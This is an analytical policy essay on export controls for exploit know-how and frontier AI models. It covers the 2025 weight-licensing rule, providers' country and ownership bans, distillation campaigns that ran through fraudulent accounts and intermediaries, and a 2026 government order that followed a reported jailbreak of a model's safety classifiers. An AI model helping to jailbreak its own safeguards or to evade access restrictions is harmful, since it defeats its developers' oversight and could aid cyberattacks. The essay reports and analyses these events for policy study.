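Suppose a researcher in Boston finds an unpatched flaw in an email program. She writes a description of the flaw, a working exploit, and notes on building exploits that get past the program's protections, but publishes none of them. She sends all three files to a friend who does similar research at a private company in Germany, and later offers them to a Chinese government agency that wants to buy them. Under the intrusion-software controls alone, the results are as follows.

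| | Germany, 2015 proposal | Germany, final rule | Chinese agency, 2015 proposal | Chinese agency, final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the flaw | Disputed | No license | Disputed | No license |
| Finished exploit | Disputed | No license | Disputed | No license |
| Notes on building exploits | License needed | No license | License needed | License needed |

Under the 2015 proposal, the researcher would have needed a license to send her notes to her friend in Germany. She might have been refused, because the flaw was a zero-day and the presumption of denial applied to allies too. Under the final rule, the notes are still controlled technology, and the exemption for vulnerability disclosure does not apply because the friend is not responsible for fixing the email program. But ACE covers private users in Germany, so she needs no license unless she has reason to think he will break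 into someone's system.

ACE does not cover the Chinese agency. If she instead gave the notes to a Chinese government response team to get the flaw fixed, she would not need a license, because the 2017 exemption for technology applies to any recipient. The exemption does not cover software that delivers exploits, so she would still need a license to send that team such software.

The Wassenaar members left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, so these entries do not stop her from selling the agency a finished exploit, though they do stop her from explaining how to write more. Other rules might prevent the sale. The State Department controls some military exploits as weapons, and the EAR's military-intelligence provision might also apply.

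### What this means for AI models

An AI model that is good at finding flaws has the same two uses as the researcher's notes. Just Security argues that people can use AI to patch flaws at scale almost as easily as they can use it to hack. Krell, a commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools*, described the ability behind the June 2026 order (reading a codebase and identifying its flaws) as ordinary code review.

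The 2021 entries probably do not cover a general-purpose model, since its developer did not specially design it to command or deliver intrusion software. BIS also considers that running a penetration-testing tool from a server in the United States for a client abroad is not an export. A government that wants to restrict such models would therefore need a different control, whose effect would depend largely on its exemptions. Without exemptions, a ban on foreign users would block both foreign spies and foreign companies that want to repair their own software. The same is true of the entries on cyber tools in China's draft controls of October 2026.

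Copying the 2017 exemptions would be difficult, though. A researcher who reports a flaw chooses the recipient and usually knows whether that person can fix it. The provider of a hosted model sees some code and a request to find its flaws, and the request may look the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or a thief. The provider could approve categories of customer in advance, much as ACE favors banks and hospitals. That is easier to administer but would tend to miss volunteers and small companies that maintain widely used software.

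The 2015 episode also shows the value of consulting people before a control takes effect. BIS did not understand what its proposal would do to research, and it found out from the comments while the rule was still a draft. A large group of cybersecurity leaders told the administration that the June 2026 order was misguided, according to WIRED's *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, but by then the order was already in force.

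## Licenses for model weights: the US rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, BIS put AI models on the Commerce Control List. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on January 13, 2025, and gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it. Most of the rule concerned the advanced chips that developers use to train models, but a shorter part required a license, with exceptions, to send the weights of the most capable models anywhere outside the United States. The government dropped the rule two days before the May deadline. The rule still shows how officials would have decided who could have a frontier model when they had a year to think about it, and that approach was very different from the one officials took in June 2026.

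### Why BIS chose the weights

A developer writes a model's architecture as code, then trains the model on huge amounts of data, adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Rivals can often read about an architecture or reverse engineer it. But without trained weights the model produces nonsense, and training them takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. BIS concluded that if it controlled both weights and chips, it could keep a frontier model from countries that already knew roughly how it worked.

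The rule cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could support military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. BIS noted that having the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and that further copying would be hard to stop.

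BIS also wanted to monitor exports to friendly countries, because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. Weights are much easier to pass on than chips.

The argument about copying is strong, because copies of weights, like copies of PGP, can't be recalled. But a license requirement does little against theft, because it only restrains people who follow the law. BIS tried to address this by attaching security conditions to copies kept abroad. The control on weights did not require developers to protect the copies on their own servers in the United States, where a spy might steal them just as easily.

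### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights, or parameters, of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. In the entry, BIS gave regional stability and anti-terrorism as the reasons for the control, although the last digits of 4E091 suggest national security.

BIS used the computing power spent on training as a stand-in for a model's ability because, for a given architecture, models trained with more of it generally perform better. It left out models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. China's draft controls of October 2026 use the same threshold.

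The usual estimate of the computing a training run needs is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. A technical note in the rule explains the 6. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

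6 × (1 × 10^12) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^26

operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens it would need 9.6 × 10^25 and fall just short.

The estimate can easily be wrong because many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only the parameters used should go into the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters on each token, training it on 17 trillion tokens would take only a tenth of the computation set as the threshold.

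The rule counted operations from both pretraining, the long first phase, and the fine-tuning that follows, but people also tend to apply the formula only to pretraining. The model trained on 16 trillion tokens would have reached the threshold if its developer had used another 4 × 10^24 operations for later training.

Some of the computing behind synthetic data also counted toward the threshold. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. Suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, half of them on answers from an unpublished model that took 9 × 10^25 to train. Neither training run reaches the threshold, but the small model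 counts as more than 1.1 × 10^26 and is controlled. This provision would have covered many distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

The rule did not count the computing a model uses to answer questions. A model that uses more computing on each answer can often solve harder problems, so two models with the same training compute may differ considerably in ability. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures.

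### Open-weight models and weaker closed ones

The entry did not cover published weights. Users could also fine-tune an open-weight model without bringing the result under control, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5.)

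BIS argued that open-weight models let small research groups study safety and let small companies build products such as translation tools. It believed the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

An American developer could therefore publish its weights worldwide without a license, but needed one to send the same weights privately to a company in Brazil. In practice, the control depended on developers having commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

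BIS also exempted closed models that were no better than the best open-weight model, reasoning that they would not be worth stealing. The threshold was the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open-weight one on common benchmarks. If that number was 3 × 10^26, closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt. It did not matter who had published the open model, so a Chinese release could have exempted American models from licensing. The rule in effect incorporated the foreign-availability argument from the encryption disputes.

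### Who could have the weights

A license exception covered companies with headquarters in the United States or in 18 favored places: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and, in the European Union, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. These companies could keep weights in most of the world if the data center was secure enough. They had to store the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection. They also had to vet staff who could enter unescorted, and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo.

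Companies headquartered anywhere else, including Poland, India and Brazil, needed a license, which BIS would refuse by default. A Polish company was therefore hardly better off than a Chinese one in getting access to weights. These countries could still buy limited numbers of advanced chips, and approved data centers there could have more, up to a level that BIS estimated was about 12 months behind the frontier.

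The rule also applied to weights that had never been in the United States, if the model was above the threshold and had been trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. A French company that trained such a model in Norway on American chips would have needed a US license to give the weights to a Brazilian customer.

Foreign staff inside the United States were mostly exempt from the worldwide license requirement. It did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or a favored country, whatever the employee's nationality. An American AI laboratory could show its weights to a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff in California. The exemption did not mention the separate anti-terrorism controls, so sharing weights with nationals of Iran, North Korea or Syria might still have required a license. The exemption did not cover visiting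 researchers, or the staff of, for example, an Indian company's California office.

The rule did not cover ordinary hosted access. BIS wrote that it was imposing "no new restrictions" on applications or on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies' software uses a hosted model. It wanted people around the world to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places. BIS also said that data centers abroad could keep providing API access unless the government put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

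For a closed model above the threshold and better than any open-weight one, the main results were as follows.

| Who gets access | License position |
|---|---|
| French company, storing the weights in France or Brazil | No license if the data center meets the security conditions |
| French company, storing the weights in China | License needed |
| Brazilian company, storing the weights in Brazil or France | License needed, refusal presumed |
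| Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US developer in California | No license |
| Customer in Brazil or China using the hosted model | No new restriction |

Under the rule, where a company had its headquarters and where it kept the weights mattered most. An individual's nationality mattered much less, and a customer's nationality did not matter at all.

### Objections

Nvidia and some other AI companies opposed the rule, according to Kharon, a risk-intelligence company. When the Trump administration dropped it, BIS sided with them, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". BIS also called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

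The complaint about complexity is fair for the chip provisions, which include country caps, company caps and several new license exceptions, but less persuasive for the weight provisions. Few models were near the threshold, their developers rarely shared the weights, and American companies could use the exception for their own data centers in most countries. MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, defended the framework as an important step forward in thinking about global access to advanced technology.

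The division of friendly countries is harder to defend. The favored list included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members and left out NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal. BIS said in May 2025 that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS had earlier justified the list by saying that the favored places had measures to stop sensitive technology from leaking and economies that would use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Countries off the list also kept hosted access, which is probably enough for most businesses but is not enough for a government that wants to run a frontier model on its own computers, where no foreign provider can switch it off. The rule let such a government negotiate for more chips but gave it no similar way to get weights.

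### From non-enforcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Accounts differ on whether it also repealed the rule that day, partly because of the department's wording. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, compares two versions of the press release. The web page of May 13 said the department had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF dated May 12 said it had "initiated" one. The department later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

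This left companies in an awkward position. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on weights. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, said in June 2025 that she would advise clients "to comply with the rules as they are published", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

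BIS sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, in response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

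The formal repeal seems to have come in November 2026. Gayed's investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that BIS rescinded the rule in the Federal Register and exempted US-headquartered companies from new restrictions in five countries. This matches an interim rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The interim rule took effect on November 19, restored the earlier license requirements for chips, and added new ones for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If Gayed is right, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for about 18 months before BIS repealed it.

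It is less certain that BIS also rescinded 4E091. BIS had earlier planned to rescind only "portions" of the framework, and its announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is about chips and servers and does not mention model weights. The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models. But the department had promised not to enforce it, and the entry would not have covered customers who used the models over the internet.

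## AI companies' own bans by country and ownership

US AI companies had restricted access to their models by country for years before the June 2026 order. Export law accounts for some of these restrictions, since Cuba, Iran and North Korea are under US embargo. But OpenAI and Anthropic chose on their own to refuse customers in China, where even the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict hosted access.

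### Country lists

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a list of places where developers may build on its models through its API. It warns that it may block or suspend anyone who uses its services outside those places, but it does not list the places it excludes or give its reasons. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* is a similar list for its chatbot. In spring 2026 both lists left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela.

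They differed on 13 other countries, which were on OpenAI's list but not Anthropic's: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. A programmer in Ethiopia, for example, could build an app on OpenAI's models but could not chat with Claude.

A company may leave out a country it doesn't consider a threat. When Anthropic opened Claude's website to 95 countries in 2023, it left out Canada, and VentureBeat noted that Google's chatbot Bard wasn't available there either.

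The companies include these lists in their contracts. By March 2024, Anthropic's terms for customers on Google's cloud limited them and their users to supported countries (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic's general commercial terms have a similar clause, so a French bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude is also responsible for keeping it from users in Moscow.

### OpenAI's cut-off of July 2024

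China was not on OpenAI's list of supported countries and territories in early 2024, but developers there were still using the API. On June 24, OpenAI emailed users that it would take extra measures from July 9 to block API traffic from places outside the list, which then had 188 entries. The change affected mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, according to *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (Shi, 2024).

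BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that two Chinese competitors, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, posted notices encouraging developers using OpenAI's products to switch to theirs. As with encryption in the 1990s, customers who lost access to the American product could buy a local one, though not necessarily one as good.

The cut-off also caused trouble for people who wanted to obey it. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning and tried to block traffic from unsupported regions. The developer ran several projects, each with its own API key (a password that identifies a program to OpenAI), and could not work out which ones had users there.

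### Anthropic's ownership rule

A Chinese company can get around an AI company's list of supported countries by setting up a subsidiary in one of them, such as Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to bar organizations controlled by owners in regions where it doesn't sell, wherever those organizations operate. The ban includes any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions.

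Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Staff at a foreign subsidiary may find it hard to refuse, whatever they want themselves. Anthropic worried that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products for hostile militaries, or train their own models on Claude's answers. It also objected that they could use Claude "to compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. This reason is at least partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those companies.

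An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce the company's revenue by an amount in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). OpenAI had cut off China a year earlier, which Semafor overlooked when it called Anthropic's rule the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic may well have been the first to restrict access by ownership, though the US government had used a similar test a few months before in its restriction on NVIDIA's H20 chip.

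Ownership can be hard to trace. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company only 36 percent of the German firm. But the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the German firm, so Anthropic's rule probably bars all three.

In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to ban employees of Russian companies even if they worked abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the previous year and that the country lists from May and November were identical. According to Meduza, the rules bar anyone physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees in other countries, and companies in which people or organizations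 from those regions hold a controlling stake.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its update, which took effect on November 12, as a clarification. But the 2025 announcement gave only companies as examples of majority owners, while the newer wording includes individuals. The change could affect a Chinese founder who has moved to Singapore and owns a company there. Meduza writes that the rule covers owners "from" unsupported regions, which would include the founder, while EconoTimes writes of owners "there", which would exclude someone now living in Singapore.

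Both companies have also tightened their rules for intermediaries. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to resell Claude without permission or to help anyone get around the regional restrictions. EconoTimes reports that from November 20, 2026, third-party services that connect users directly to OpenAI's models must get the company's approval, meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

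### What a provider can check

All these rules depend on facts about the customer that the provider has to find out. Suppose a provider wants to serve everyone except a Chinese state-owned company with an office in Paris. Each available check produces different errors.

| Check | Cost | Wrongly admits | Wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network location | Very little | The company's Paris staff | A French engineer on a trip to Shanghai |
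| Country of payment card | Little, but free accounts have no card | The Paris office, if it has a French bank account | A student in Paris who still banks in China |
| Phone number | A text message per account | Paris staff with French numbers | A new immigrant who has kept her old number |
| Company ownership | Research on each business customer, sometimes in several countries' registers | Staff who sign up as private individuals | A German factory with a Chinese majority owner and no state ties |
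| Identity document | Processing, delay, and sensitive data to protect | Paris staff with genuine documents | People who have no valid document or won't share it |
| Citizenship | The same, plus rules for dual nationals and residents | French citizens who work for the company | A Chinese dissident living in Paris |

Providers combine these checks. Anthropic, for example, tells customers whose cards are declined to make sure the billing address matches the card's country of origin and is in a supported location. Combining checks can catch more ineligible users, but it also creates more chances to block legitimate ones.

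The simpler checks show roughly where someone is or where they have an account, not their nationality. The Canadian engineer in California, from the first section's example, would pass every location check, but a rule against foreign persons would exclude her. Such a rule would not cover the permanent resident born in China, but a provider that saw only his Chinese passport would probably turn him away, so it would have to ask for his green card as well.

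Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a selfie in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Access from an unsupported region or signs of unauthorized resale can prompt a check. The results have been inconsistent. One paying user said Anthropic accepted a Chinese passport but later revoked access. Another passed a check on October 31, then failed a second one on November 12 and lost the account. Others passed with Chinese passports and kept using Claude. In October, Meduza reported complaints from users who said they lost their accounts after showing a Russian passport.

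None of the rules described above bars anyone for citizenship alone. Anthropic may have closed the accounts because it already suspected these users of being in an unsupported region, not because of their passports. But a reviewer might also take a Chinese or Russian passport as evidence of where the user lives. Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures by November 12, so outsiders can't tell how often either happens.

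Even an accurate check flags many innocent people when offenders are rare. If a provider has 10 million accounts and 24,000 are false, a detector that finds 90 percent of the false accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine ones would flag 21,600 false accounts and 99,760 genuine ones. More than four in five of the flagged users would be innocent. A provider therefore has good reason to ask for an ID before closing an account, though this means collecting identity documents mostly from innocent customers.

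Checks on a provider's own customers also don't cover the people those customers serve. If a developer in Madrid builds an app on Claude, Anthropic can check the developer's passport, but that doesn't identify the app's users.

### How well the bans have held

The best figures on leakage come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), in which the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers had gained access through intermediaries.

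Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three campaigns mainly sought Claude's strongest abilities, such as reasoning, writing code and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions and grade answers. Such grades can be used to train a model. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

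Anthropic said it had identified the developers with high confidence from technical records. It said some of the records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check much of it. TechInformed reported that none of the three developers had publicly responded to the accusations or answered journalists' questions when its article appeared.

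Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins", and Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objected to distilling a competitor's model without permission and from a country where that competitor doesn't sell. A customer in a supported country who trained a model on Claude's answers without permission would also break Anthropic's usage policy, but not its regional ban.

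Anthropic also claimed that recent progress at the Chinese laboratories depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but its figures don't establish that. If an average answer were 2,000 tokens long, DeepSeek would have collected 300 million tokens and MiniMax 26 billion, while the full training of a large model can take more than 10 trillion. The comparison doesn't refute the claim either, because a relatively small set of good answers can improve a model a lot in the last stages of training. Settling the question would require comparing models trained with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could easily do.

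Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion. It has long supported export controls on chips, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for these controls because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

In June 2026 Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of another very large distillation campaign. The following month, The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Ant Financial and other Chinese companies had unauthorized access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that ByteDance allegedly had access and that some of the companies used overseas subsidiaries. If so, ten months after its introduction, the ownership rule was still not stopping the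 arrangement it was designed to prevent. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing more accounts.

These numbers cover only the misuse that Anthropic detected, and nobody has counted the people the bans kept out, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The expected revenue loss suggests that the ownership rule turned away many companies that had been paying openly. The bans have worked much less well against large companies that badly want access. Distillation is relatively easy to notice because it takes many similar requests. Someone who wants help with a single cyberattack needs far fewer and would probably be much harder to find.

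### Leaving it to the companies

Letting companies run these bans has practical advantages. They can see their own traffic, and they can change their terms without waiting for a new regulation. They can also restrict hosted access without resolving whether it counts as an export. If a company excludes someone by mistake, that person can often turn to a competitor. A government ban on all foreigners would cut them off from every American provider at once.

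Companies can also consider what a customer does, which may matter more than where the customer comes from. Anthropic runs verification programs through which users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for less restrictive safeguards. A nationality rule would not help Anthropic distinguish a hospital's security team from a thief in the same city.

On the other hand, people who are excluded have little protection. OpenAI gives no reasons for its omissions, and Anthropic gives only general ones. Some users told EconoTimes that Anthropic's support pages kept redirecting them when they tried to sort out an identity check. A company also has commercial motives when it decides who may use its product, especially if it is excluding competitors. A government agency can make mistakes too, but courts and legislators can usually demand an explanation.

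The strictest company may also lose business to competitors with looser rules. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that responsible AI companies "can and should take decisive action" to keep the technology out of adversaries' hands. Five months later, in its post on distillation, it wrote that "no company can solve this alone" and asked the rest of the industry, cloud providers and policymakers for help. It probably does need their help, because one company can't compel its competitors to refuse the same customers or force foreign intermediaries to reveal who their customers are.

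When only one company sells a model with a particular ability, its own ban can restrict access about as well as a government order could, provided the company is willing to bear the cost. Once several American companies sell comparable models, access depends largely on the least strict of them, and a rule covering all of them becomes more useful. But that rule would not bind a Chinese developer with a model of similar ability.

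## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, Anthropic decided for itself who could use its best model for finding security flaws. In April, it announced an early version of Claude Mythos and offered it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. On June 9, it released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

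Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so only Fable's safeguards kept its users from Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error.

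Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that it did not expect any safeguard to stop every narrower jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

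### The warning from Amazon

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. The administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to a person familiar with the company's discussions cited in Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026).

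On Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to discuss the model. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two officials said they were told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic offered them other executives in the meantime.

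Amodei joined three calls and argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a general jailbreak. Bessent and Cairncross disagreed, and a White House official said they felt they had "proof" after consulting the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings.

A source close to Anthropic described the first call differently in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source says officials asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes and gave no details. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

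That night Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The letter did not forbid Americans to use them, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had started asking some users for identity documents in April, but it had not checked the citizenship or immigration status of all its customers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since it turned a restriction on foreigners into an outage for American voters and businesses. But with criminal penalties for mistakes and only hours to act, most companies' lawyers would probably have recommended shutting off Fable for everyone. Mythos had far fewer users, but they worked for organizations that could well employ foreigners, and Anthropic would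 have had to identify them.

### Lutnick's letter of June 12

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. It was an is-informed letter, which BIS had also used for NVIDIA's chips. In it, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He expressly included deemed exports, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff in California.

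HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* describes the practical terms. Anthropic was to apply through BIS's ordinary online portal and mention the letter in a box for additional information. It would face "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or ending it.

Lutnick cited ECRA's provision on emerging technologies and the EAR's military-intelligence rule, but lawyers dispute whether either supports the order. He wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, but he did not give the facts behind that fear. Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and Mayer Brown adds that he did not identify the controlled items that the models were supposedly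 needed to develop or use.

The group the order barred was also a poor match for the stated fear. In the first section's example of two US residents, the order barred the Canadian engineer but not the permanent resident born in China. An order against users in the countries of concern would have matched the letter's reasoning better, though a spy there could have signed up through an intermediary elsewhere, as the Chinese AI developers had done.

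On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) asked for the facts behind the finding of risk and the names of those who had tested the model. It also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard. The last questions were what would persuade the department to restore access and who would decide. A company under such an order needs those answers most, because it can't fix the problem until it knows what the government would accept.

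### The second and third letters

The government and Anthropic were talking again by Saturday, June 13. Quartz (2026) reports that Lutnick and Cairncross represented the government on that day's calls, while co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck represented Anthropic. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. According to Fortune (2026), people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction.

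Lutnick's second letter, dated June 26, went to Brown. He cited "significant progress" and wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

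The letter did not change the restriction on Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This made some sense, since the government could name the organizations using Mythos, whereas anyone with an email address might use Fable. Oddly, though, the two letters, read literally, allowed a Canadian engineer at Anthropic to use the more dangerous version without a license, but not the public one.

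Lutnick's third letter ended the requirement for both models on June 30, after the order had lasted 18 days. He announced on X that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and withdrawn the controls, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
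| June 9 to 12 | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No one | No one |
| June 26 to 30 | No one | Approved US organizations, including their foreign staff, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | The public, within Anthropic's own country and ownership bans | Approved US organizations at first, with talks continuing about other partners |

The last entry for Mythos shows that on June 30, when the law no longer required a license, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over restoring access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners. The government therefore kept some say over who could use the model after the formal control had ended.

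### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser and former AI czar, gave the administration's account on X on June 13. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the government had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's report of the post, Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration issued the order "reluctantly". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

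Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. It wrote on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws. Other public models could also find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled a model over a finding like this, no company could release a new one.

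Anthropic's first statement mentioned only that Fable had found flaws. In the June 30 post, the company disclosed that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This is somewhat less reassuring, because a working exploit takes an attacker further than a description of a flaw does. Anthropic still described all of the work as routine defense, and said the classifiers had treated it as a borderline case.

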